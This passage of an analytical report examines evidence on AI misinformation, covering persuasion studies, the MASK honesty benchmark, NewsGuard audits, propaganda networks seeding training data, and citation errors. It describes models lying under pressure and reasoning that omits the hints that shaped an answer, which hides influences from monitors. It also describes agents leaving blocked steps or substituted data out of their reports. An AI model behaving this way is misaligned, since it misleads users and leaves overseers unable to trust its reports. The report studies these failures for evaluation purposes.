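Further training raised the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting by up to 27%. With a 51% increase, a model that had moved opinion by 10 points would move it by about 15. Hackenburg and colleagues expect these methods to matter more for persuasion than larger models or arguments tailored to the individual. The methods worked by exploiting the models' ability to find and use information quickly, and where they increased persuasiveness, they also systematically reduced accuracy.

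This means that a campaign could spread misinformation by asking a model to be as convincing as possible, without requesting any false statements. Such a case falls between a model inventing falsehoods on its own and a user requesting them, and a test that only asks models to write known falsehoods would miss it. The result does not show that false claims persuade better than true ones, because a model that has to produce many supporting facts may run out of accurate ones.

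### Careless speech and a duty to tell the truth

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) focus on harm, so they don't need to settle what a model intends. They call the harm "careless speech" and describe it as cumulative and long-term. They are concerned that a very large number of slightly wrong answers could gradually degrade what people know and make it more uniform, even if one such answer, such as a flawed account of a historical treaty, may do no noticeable damage to the student who reads it.

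Wachter looked for existing duties to tell the truth in EU human rights law, the AI Act, the Digital Services Act, the Product Liability Directive and the proposed AI Liability Directive, according to a University of Toronto seminar announcement. According to a University of Oxford summary (2024), the proposed duty would require providers to be open about their training data and their models' limitations, explain their fine-tuning, and build fact-checking and confidence scores into the output. Wachter argues that current rules encourage companies to limit their liability and maximise profit instead of making models more truthful.

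These requirements are milder than the phrase "duty to tell the truth" suggests, since a provider could meet all of them while its model still gave some false answers. That is sensible, because nobody can guarantee that every answer is true, and liability for each error would lead providers to make their models refuse difficult questions.

A more serious objection concerns who decides what is true. Wachter wants "public governance of truth" in language models. This raises few problems for drug interactions but many more for a war in progress, where official accounts may be wrong and a public body could penalise the people who correct them. Another difficulty is that a court would struggle to attribute any part of the harm to one provider if it came from millions of minor errors by several companies' models. Duties about process, such as disclosing how a provider fine-tunes its model, avoid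 that problem because a regulator can check compliance without proving harm.

### Whether frequent hallucination is deception

The Code's glossary defines deception by its effect, as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, and requires no intent. Under the recital on interpretation, this meaning applies wherever the chapter uses the word. Suppose a chatbot gives a false answer to 12% of the difficult questions it receives, as Claude Fable 5.2 did on AA-Omniscience, and has no aim beyond answering. Whether it deceives depends mostly on the word "systematically":

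| Meaning of "systematically" | Does the chatbot deceive? |
|---|---|
| Often and predictably | Yes, if users believe its answers |
| In a consistent direction | Only where it gives many people the same false belief |
| In pursuit of a goal | No |

The drafters seem to have had goal-directed behaviour in mind, since the glossary's example is the evasion of oversight, but the example does not narrow the definition. If the word means "in a consistent direction", a chatbot that makes up a different birthday each time does not deceive, while one that repeats the same propaganda story to everyone does. This is odd because the second chatbot may just be relaying what it found.

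Even then, the definition requires that someone form a false belief, and a false statement with a prominent warning may mislead nobody. A carefully selected set of true statements can also deceive, so the definition is in one respect broader than misinformation.

Read literally, then, the definition does cover a model that hallucinates often enough and is believed. The drafters probably did not mean this, since the separate entry for hallucination would then add little. Samwald and colleagues also call for interpreting the chapter according to its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. For that purpose, evaluators need to know whether a false answer comes from ignorance or something else, because more knowledge would fix only the answers that come from ignorance.

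### Comparing what a model says with what it otherwise says

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) introduces a test to separate lying from ignorance. It defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent of causing the receiver to believe the statement. Because it is debatable whether models have beliefs, the test instead uses the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to say something else.

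Each test item has a factual proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test then has three steps:

1. The model receives a "pressure prompt", in which a false answer would serve some purpose, such as making a press statement look better.
2. The model receives neutral questions about the same fact several times. If its answers are inconsistent, the evaluators record that it has no belief.
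3. Another language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims.

The comparison keeps honesty apart from accuracy, as some possible answers to the poverty question show:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Honest | Accurate |
| 11.4% | 4% | Lie | Accurate |
| 15% | 15% | Honest | Inaccurate |
| 15% | 11.4% | Lie | Inaccurate |
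| Varies | Any | No belief, so not a lie | No clear belief |

The fourth row is an odd result of the definition, because the model lies even though its statement is true. A typical hallucination falls in the third or last row, neither of which counts as lying.

The separation is not perfect, however. Simhi and colleagues found models that answered a question correctly and then got it wrong when the wording changed. If a pressure prompt caused such an error through its wording alone, MASK would count the error as a lie. Ren and colleagues report that models often acknowledged having lied when asked afterwards, which makes this misclassification less of a worry but does not rule it out for individual answers.

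Among the ten models listed in the original study of 30, the share of items on which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a Spearman correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking) but also to lie more often under pressure (a correlation of −0.60 between compute and honesty). This supports treating honesty as a propensity that general ability scores do not capture.

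Some later models do much better. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private items, lists honesty scores from about 42 to 96, measured as the percentage of items on which a model did not lie. Extended reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 72.3 to 82.1, but o3-mini's score fell slightly, from 49.7 at low reasoning effort to 46.8 at high effort. For newer Claude models, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports 95.4% for Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Opus 4.6.

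The score counts evasive answers and missing beliefs as not lying, and Scale Labs puts their share at roughly 25% to 35%. A model that scores 95% may therefore have given an explicitly honest answer on only 60% to 70% of the items. Small differences in score deserve some caution, because the automated verdicts agreed with human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150.

Progress has also been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it was more likely than those models to follow system prompts that called for false claims. But it was less likely than earlier models to misdescribe its inputs or to report unfinished tasks as complete. A single release can evidently improve on some of these tendencies and worsen on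 others, which one overall "honesty" score would not show.

MASK covers part of the third route to misinformation, because 12.4% of its private items ask for disinformation, about half of them directly. It provides little evidence about whether models lie on their own initiative, because Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not check for it in the model. In 27% of the private items, the system prompt supplies the true facts and encourages a false account of them. A model that complies may be following instructions too readily, which is different from having its own reason to deceive, though it still matters for users of a company's sales chatbot. The test also does not count lies of omission, so a model would not lose points for withholding an awkward fact.

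### Audits of false news claims

A model can also pass MASK while spreading misinformation, if it repeats what it finds online. NewsGuard tests this by putting false claims from the news to leading chatbots. Its figures show why refusals matter to the result. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. But NewsGuard also gives a broader failure rate, which counts refusals to answer, and this fell from 49% to 35%. Together with the results for July 2025 from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the rates break down as follows:

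| Month | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Between August 2024 and August 2025, chatbots both repeated and debunked more false claims because they stopped refusing to answer. Among the questions they answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, a real deterioration but less than a doubling. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to fewer refusals and to web access, both of which also made the chatbots more useful for some questions.

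The rate also jumped by 15 percentage points between July and August 2025. The models are unlikely to have changed that much in a month. NewsGuard picks new claims for its audits, and in a round with ten claims, one that fooled every chatbot would add 10 points to the overall rate. The audits are therefore better for comparing chatbots within a round than for following a trend. Chatbots differed widely in August 2025. Euronews (2025) reported false claims in 57% of answers from Inflection's Pi, 40% from ChatGPT, 17% from Gemini and 10% from Claude.

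In January 2026, eleven chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). The latest round, in May, again tested eleven chatbots on ten false claims, but the public summary of the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) does not give an overall rate.

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard ran the most recent test with published results. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). NewsGuard put the 30 questions to the six most used chatbots in the United States, all with web access. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it correctly at some point and reached the right conclusion.

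The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six rejected the premise. The chatbots also failed less often than ordinary search engines. A search engine counted as failing when the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood. AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often than the links did.

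The chatbots did well, but this result doesn't show that they improved over the year, because the debunking rate was already 75% in July 2025. NPR's six chatbots also did not include Pi or Perplexity, which had the highest rates of false claims in August 2025. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the supposed failures contained useful context. The first objection is fair, since failing on one in four propaganda stories does not mean that a quarter of all news answers are false.

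The point about context is weaker. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI presented the story as a report by the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer's first caution came in the sixth paragraph, so a user who read only the opening would have seen a false story attributed to a respectable source.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

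Some of the falsehoods that chatbots repeat may have been published for chatbots to pick up. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported. The project called this tactic "LLM grooming". A month later NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

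Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute this explanation. They argue that chatbots cite Pravda sites when reliable sources have published little on a topic (a "data void"). They also criticise NewsGuard for not releasing its full set of prompts, for using obscure questions, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation.

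In their own test, the researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times from each of two countries, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the disinformation and 34 (8%) cited Pravda sites. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Almost all the Pravda citations came in response to very specific questions that closely matched Pravda stories, and hardly any came from prompts about widely debunked claims.

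The low rates are reassuring, but the chatbots handled the source poorly. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without endorsing the claim, only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". Other evidence supports the role of data voids. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that AI tools are more often inaccurate when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are common.

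Data voids explain how Pravda material gets into a chatbot's answer, but not whether anyone put it there for that purpose. A network that wanted to influence chatbots would have most success with topics that nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues argue that such a network would concentrate on niche stories, whereas Pravda copies pro-Kremlin content of every kind. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, because mass copying takes little effort and would fill many gaps without the network having to find them first. Lawfare describes another possibility, in which propagandists spread a story through many fringe outlets to reach human readers and chatbots pick it up as a side effect.

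Their test also looked mainly at the sources chatbots cite, which come from web searches. A model trained on Pravda articles might repeat their claims without citing anything. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, examined this possibility in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab says the network's settings make its pages easy for automated crawlers to find, and considers it almost certain that the network is intended to shape models' answers.

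The settings are weak evidence of intent, because any website that wants to appear in search results makes itself easy to crawl. The 40,000 articles would also be only 0.002% of a single monthly release of Common Crawl, which has about 2 billion pages. But on an obscure topic, a few articles could be most of what a model learns.

To test whether a model had learned such content, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B the first sentence of known propaganda articles and let it continue. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so a model does not necessarily learn material that is in the archive. The test could not cover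 most of Pravda's articles, because they appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

The evidence shows that state propaganda can enter a model through training, but not that Pravda's has done so or that this explains chatbots' answers about its stories. The remedy depends on how the propaganda reaches the chatbot. A company can immediately block a website from its chatbot's searches, whereas DFRLab considers full retraining the only fix for material a model has already absorbed. That view is probably too pessimistic, since later training can change a model's answers, and Wack and colleagues found that fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve them. Filtering the data beforehand is simpler, and it works regardless of what the network's operators intended. The Code lists reviews of training data for signs of poisoning or tampering among the methods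 signatories can use to analyse a systemic risk.

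## Hiding or misstating where information came from

Most of the chatbot answers that cited Pravda sites showed where the material came from but not what kind of source it was. Whether such answers "obscure sources of information" depends on how one reads the word "obscure". At least four readings are plausible:

- **Inventing a source.** When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK tested Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT, all three produced links that looked credible but did not exist, according to BBC and EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The EBU is the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters.
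- **Citing a real source that does not support the claim.** A version of GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, but its source discussed only biphasic ones, which use less current. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) gives this example.
- **Giving no source, or a copy in place of the original.** *USA Today* blocks ChatGPT's crawler, the program that collects web pages, yet ChatGPT cited a *USA Today* article as republished by Yahoo News. This case is from CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.
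- **Leaving out what actually shaped the answer.** A prompt mentions that a professor favours option C, and the model switches from B to C. It then defends C on its merits and never mentions the professor.

A database search can expose an invented article, but an evaluator has to read a real one to find out that it contradicts the claim. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) divides citation errors further, with separate codes for sources that contradict the claim, sources on an unrelated subject, citations too vague to trace and wrong identifiers.

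"Obscure" can also imply a purpose, as when a company obscures its losses, or only an effect, as when fog obscures a road. The effect is the better test for this entry because the Code's glossary defines deception without requiring intent, and because an evaluator can observe how an answer affects a reader's understanding but not whether the model intended that effect. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described Gemini as "overly eager to please" because Gemini credited Yle without a link, which may be a fair description of the output but isn't evidence of a motive.

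Taken literally, though, an effect test would cover every answer a model gives from memory. A narrower version seems workable, in which an answer obscures its source if it misleads the user about where the information came from. This would cover a chatbot that writes "according to CBC News" above five links, none of them to CBC, but not one that states the boiling point of water without a link. A missing source would count mainly when the user asked for one or when the answer implies that it has one.

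### How an answer gets its links

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, describe how products with search usually build a cited answer. A search system finds pages, and software puts the user's question and the pages into a prompt. The model then writes an answer, with links attached to individual statements. "Deep research" agents go through several rounds of searching and reasoning and write a long report. Each stage allows a different failure, as these cases from CJR and the BBC and EBU show:

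| Stage | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The system finds a copy instead of the original | Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of *Texas Tribune* articles in three of ten queries |
| Selection | The system uses an unsuitable page | Perplexity used a satirical column as evidence of hostility towards Tesla owners |
| Writing | The model adds a claim that the page does not make | Perplexity said the German news programme *Tagesschau* described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian, but the cited page did not |
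| Attaching links | The link leads to the wrong page, or to none | Gemini credited a claim to CBC News and linked to NPR |

A model without search writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by producing a plausible author, title and year. Search can reduce this problem but does not always prevent it. In the tests that Stanford HAI describes, four of five models invented many web addresses, and the problem disappeared in the one that searched first. But CJR later found that more than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 contained made-up or broken addresses, although both could search. These models probably generated the addresses instead of copying them from the search results. A developer could prevent that with ordinary software that rejects any link the search did not return.

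*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* compares three ways of attaching citations: the model cites while it writes, adds citations to a finished answer, or writes only from sentences chosen beforehand. If the model adds citations afterwards, a cited page may fully support a claim even though the model didn't use that page to produce it.

### Support is not the same as reliance

A model might recall from training that Elon Musk comes from South Africa, write this down, and then find and cite a newspaper article that confirms it. The article supports the claim, but the model did not rely on it. The same is true if a model takes a claim from a Reddit thread but links to a newspaper article that happens to agree.

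A reader who only wants to check a claim needs to know whether the cited source supports it. A publisher whose article the model used without credit, or an investigator tracing how a piece of propaganda reached an answer, needs to know which sources the model relied on. Reliance is much harder to measure than support. An auditor can test support by reading the linked page, but to test reliance they would have to remove or alter the page, ask again, and repeat this often enough to rule out chance.

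Some experiments alter the pages a model retrieves. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues cite one, ClashEval, in which models replaced correct knowledge with incorrect retrieved content more than 60% of the time. The citation audits below check only whether sources support the claims they are cited for, so a good score does not show that an answer has disclosed where its information came from.

### Citation precision and recall

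Citation precision is the share of attached links that support the claim they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims that have a supporting link:

precision = supporting links / all links

recall = claims with a supporting link / all claims that need one.

Take an answer about a city's trams that makes five claims and has four links:

| Claim | Link | Does the linked page support the claim? |
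|---|---|---|
| The network opened in 1901 | A | Yes |
| It has 42 stops | B | Yes |
| A ticket costs €2 | C | Yes |
| It carries 9 million passengers a year | D | No |
| It is the oldest network in the country | None | – |

Three of the four links support their claims, so precision is 75%. Three of the five claims have a supporting link, so recall is 60%. If the model dropped link D, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 60%. A model can therefore get perfect precision by providing a link for only the claim it can best support, so an evaluator needs both numbers.

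Neither number measures truth. The network may well be the oldest in the country, and page A may have the wrong year.

Some audits are more lenient and accept a statement if any page listed in the answer supports it. If page A also gave the number of passengers, four of the five tram claims would pass. But a reader who clicked on D to check that number would not find it.

### References written from memory

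*GhostCite* (2026) has the best-checked recent figure for invented references. It sent models 22,800 requests for references in a fixed format and extracted 331,809 citations from the replies. An automated check classed 50.29% of them as invalid. People then rechecked 400 citations from each group. All 400 classed as valid were real, but so were 8 of the 400 classed as invalid. If we correct for this 2% error rate, about 49% of all the citations were invented.

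That rate is very high, but it applies to models asked for a list of references, which is probably when they invent the most. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that earlier studies found rates from 18% to 95%, depending on the model and how it was asked.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten commercial models in four academic fields against three databases. No model produced citations unless the prompt asked for them, and Naser concludes that citation hallucination is "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic". This contrast is misleading, because a propensity is always a tendency to do something in certain situations, and being asked for references is an ordinary situation.

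Chatbots also differ in whether they give sources without being asked. In *Trust, truth and transparency*, a study of nine chatbots answering questions about surgery, four always gave references unprompted and Gemini did so in all but one answer. The other four, including the standard version of ChatGPT-5, gave none unprompted. All nine supplied references on request. Users can therefore usually get sources by asking, but a model that cannot search may make them up.

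The pattern of errors fits the theory of rare facts described earlier. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* cites a finding by Niimi (2025) that models describe a paper more accurately the more often it is cited. Titles are the most reliable part of a reference, and DOIs, the permanent identifiers of articles, are the least reliable. A DOI is a nearly arbitrary string, so a model cannot work it out from the article's other details.

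Some false references are only partly invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Ansari (2026) of 100 false references in papers accepted at an AI conference, of which 66 were wholly invented and 27 had some corrupted details. These references had already got past reviewers, so they may be more convincing than the fakes models usually produce. The paper also cites a study in which references changed substantially between turns of a conversation, even on a fixed topic, which a test with single questions would miss. Across four versions of Llama, between 29% and 86% of the references were invented.

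Invented references also look slightly different from real ones. Naser trained a simple classifier on only the text of references, and it reached an AUROC of 0.834 on references from models it had not seen. This is good enough to flag suspicious references for a closer look, but looking them up in a database is more reliable.

### How well chatbots source the news

For the BBC and EBU study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions from real audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, ahead of accuracy at 20%.

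| Assistant | Significant issue of any kind | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini produced more than half of the answers with significant sourcing issues. Without it, the rate of such issues would have been about 18%. Gemini gave no link to any specific page in about 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made a false or unverifiable claim about a source, such as "sources such as RTBF say". None of the other assistants did this in more than 4% of answers.

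The wording of the broadcasters' questions may explain part of this. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the BBC and EBU suggest that Gemini may have followed it only by naming the broadcaster, without linking to it. Ordinary users rarely start a question that way. The journalists were also judging how assistants treated their own employers, which have a commercial interest in links and credit. But anyone can easily confirm that a link is missing or irrelevant, so bias probably explains little of the result.

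A long list of links doesn't mean that an answer is well sourced. When asked about the Gulf of America, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The other six included articles about first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak in 2012. Yle's journalists called such references "ceremonial citations" because they give an impression of research without supporting anything.

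An assistant can also misrepresent a source by treating missing information as a denial. Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian broadcaster GPB's website about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute and concluded that "according to" the site, Musk had not made one, although the site contained no information either way.

The BBC had run a similar test months earlier. On its own questions, the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. There seems to have been no full round since. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026, when the assistants used newer models. The figures are therefore better evidence of the kinds of failure than of current failure rates.

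In CJR's February 2025 test, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight chatbot search tools, for a total of 1,600 queries. The tools had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Every excerpt was easy to trace, since an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

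The tools nevertheless gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the queries. Perplexity had the lowest rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles and signalled doubt only 15 times. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more answers right than the free ones but also more wrong, because they declined to answer less often. Tests of factual questions show the same trade-off between guessing and abstaining.

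Few people use a chatbot to identify an excerpt, as CJR acknowledges, so the 60% figure is weak evidence about the links in a normal news answer. But the test is very good at isolating one skill, finding the original of a text. Agreements with publishers did not guarantee success. ChatGPT identified one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner has a partnership with OpenAI, and gave no URL for that one.

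A link can work and support the claim but still leave the reader misinformed about the source. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health information, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. NewsGuard's September 2026 audit of chatbots' election answers concerns the third question. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), seven chatbots gave 168 answers, and 81 of these (48.2%) cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper. The chatbot told the reader that a site was partisan in only one of those 81 answers.

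NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sites, so it has an interest in this finding. A fair defence of the chatbots is that the sites were disguised and an ordinary search engine would have listed them too. But a search engine shows the site itself, while a chatbot turns the site's content into a neutral summary, so the reader has fewer chances to notice a slant.

### Medical answers and research agents

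In medicine, the main worry is that a model will cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) check for this with a system called SourceCheckup. It splits each response into statements and uses a language model to compare each one with the cited pages. They tested seven models on 800 common medical questions, which gave about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

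Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. GPT-4o with web search was among the best, yet about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one. The unsupported statements seem to cluster in the same responses. If a response had five statements and each had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, only 17% of responses would be fully supported, but more than half were. A doctor would therefore do better to look for poorly supported responses than to check one random sentence in each response.

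The preprint of this study, which used five older models, found that how well answers were supported varied with the source of the question. Even the model with search fully supported only 30% of its answers to questions from Reddit, where lay people ask about their own problems. It did better on questions based on professional or patient-information pages. So people without medical training would have received the least reliable references.

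Research agents search much more, and their results vary more widely. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested nine products on 168 debate questions and 135 questions from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. A language model made about 80,000 comparisons to judge which pages supported which statements.

| Product | Links that support their statement | Relevant statements that no listed page supports | Listed pages never cited |
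|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 0% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 66.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 32.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 51.7% |

The first column measures the same thing as citation precision. GPT-5 deep research is well ahead in all three columns, which shows that an agent can support most of what it writes. YouChat listed about 57 pages per answer but cited only a third of them, so listing more pages did not help.

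Some of the numbers are doubtful. Perplexity's reports had about 30 statements and averaged one link for every five statements, or about six links per report. If 58% of these were correct, three or four statements per report had genuine support. But the middle column implies that fewer than one relevant statement per report had genuine support. Both figures can be right only if almost all the correct links belonged to statements that the judge had set aside as irrelevant, and those are mostly introductions and pleasantries. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also give Gemini's precision as 40.3% in their text and 50.3% in their table. The best product leads by enough that such errors wouldn't change its rank, but they may change the order of the others.

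### Why two audits can disagree

People often disagree about whether a page supports a claim. If a page recommends 10 mg "for most adults" and the answer recommends 10 mg, one reader will accept the citation and another will object to the missing qualifier. Stanford HAI reports that GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with each other. This is encouraging for automated judging, but it also means that the doctors' judgments are not a very firm standard. In the DeepTRACE study, the model's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human ones on 100 test cases.

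Web pages change too. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not read about 15% of the links because the pages were paywalled or missing. They left these links out of the calculations that needed the text. An auditor who counted them as unsupported would get worse scores from the same answers. A dead link may have been invented, or its page may have moved, and CJR counted the two cases together. CJR also ran each query only once, although a second run would probably have given some different answers.

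The results depend on the product as much as on the model. Two products based on GPT-5, one using web search and the other deep research, differed by 48 percentage points in precision. The search index, the number of pages it returns and the way the interface shows links all affect the score, and a company that builds on someone else's model may control all three. Because Point 4 of the Code is about the model, an evaluator could isolate the model's contribution by giving several models the same question and the same set of pages, then comparing only what they write and which pages they cite.

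### Influences that an answer leaves out

The hardest form of obscuring to detect is an influence that the answer never mentions, because there is no link or reference to check. Researchers study it by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint added, such as a note that an authority favours one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model mentions the hint in its reasoning. If the hint changes 200 answers and the model mentions it in 50 of those cases, the disclosure rate is 25%.

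According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Anthropic tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and found that, for some kinds of hint, their written reasoning mentioned the hint behind an answer as little as 25% of the time. These models are old now, and the rate varies with the kind of hint, so 25% is not an estimate for current products. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment in which three reasoning models disclosed hints substantially more often than models that don't reason before answering, but the experiment used only hints about the user's opinion.

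A reasoning model produces two texts, its reasoning and its final answer, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* examines them separately. This gives four possible outcomes when a hint has changed an answer:

| | The answer mentions the hint | The answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning mentions the hint | The user and the developer can both see the influence | Only someone who reads the reasoning can see it |
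| The reasoning omits the hint | Only the answer shows the influence | Neither text shows it |

The top right cell matters most for users, who usually read only the answer. A developer monitoring the reasoning would consider the model open about the hint, but the user would not know the hint had influenced the answer. The bottom right cell is worse for oversight, because monitoring the reasoning would not reveal the influence either.

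An explanation that looks complete may still be unreliable. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* also cites work on "reasoning theater", in which measurements of a model's internal activity suggested that it had settled on an answer early and then kept writing reasons. Such reasons may be true and convincing, but they didn't produce the answer. Similarly, a citation can support a claim even if the model didn't rely on it.

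A hint in a test question differs from a source in the usual sense, and nobody would expect a chatbot to list every word in a prompt that influenced its answer. Failing to disclose an influence becomes serious when the user would have discounted it if they had known, for example when a shopping assistant recommends a camera because a seller's page contained an instruction to do so.

Agents can also omit details that show where information came from when they report on their own work. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reports that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. For example, an agent asked to summarise this year's sales might be unable to find the file and use last year's figures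 instead. If it does not say so, the reader will be wrong about where the numbers came from, even though every number may match a real document.

Not every such omission obscures a source. An agent that skips a blocked step and leaves it out of its report may not have misrepresented the basis of any claim. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models could therefore report many of these obstacles but did not do so by default, so the omissions reflect propensity more than capability.

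## How false and unsourced answers spread through public information

An information ecosystem consists of the people, institutions and systems that produce, check, pass on and store information. It includes reporters, courts, scientific journals, search engines and readers who repeat what they learn. Chatbots draw on published material, and people put chatbots' answers into new publications, so errors can pass either way between them.

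Most wrong answers probably go no further than the person who asked. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) proposes four criteria for deciding when failures damage a whole system: how many people they affect, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of the individual harms, whether the harm is hard to reverse, and whether connections within the system let it spread unpredictably. An answer that gets someone's birthday wrong meets none of these criteria. ChatGPT's false claim linking a Norwegian man to child murder seriously harmed him, but Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh would not call it systemic if such cases remain exceptional.

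The second criterion is the least obvious. If a few lawyers cite cases that a chatbot made up, judges may have to check every citation, including those of careful lawyers. The extra checking can be a far greater burden than the original mistakes were.

Hacker and colleagues think hallucinations generally meet their criteria, because mass exposure to plausible falsehoods would erode trust and the facts people hold in common. This is plausible, but they describe how the damage could happen without measuring it. Whether it happens depends on several steps, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

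### From a count of errors to an amount of harm

As an illustration, suppose people ask chatbots 500 million factual questions a day and 2% of the answers are false. That makes 10 million false answers a day. How many of them do any damage depends on what happens next, and all the percentages here are made up:

| Step | Assumed share | Number per day |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | 2% of 500 million | 10 million |
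| The user believes the answer | 80% | 8 million |
| The user acts on it or passes it on | 5% | 400,000 |
| Nobody corrects it in time | 50% | 200,000 |

If the last three shares were 50%, 1% and 10%, only 5,000 errors a day would get through. The two results differ by a factor of 40, although the number of false answers is the same.

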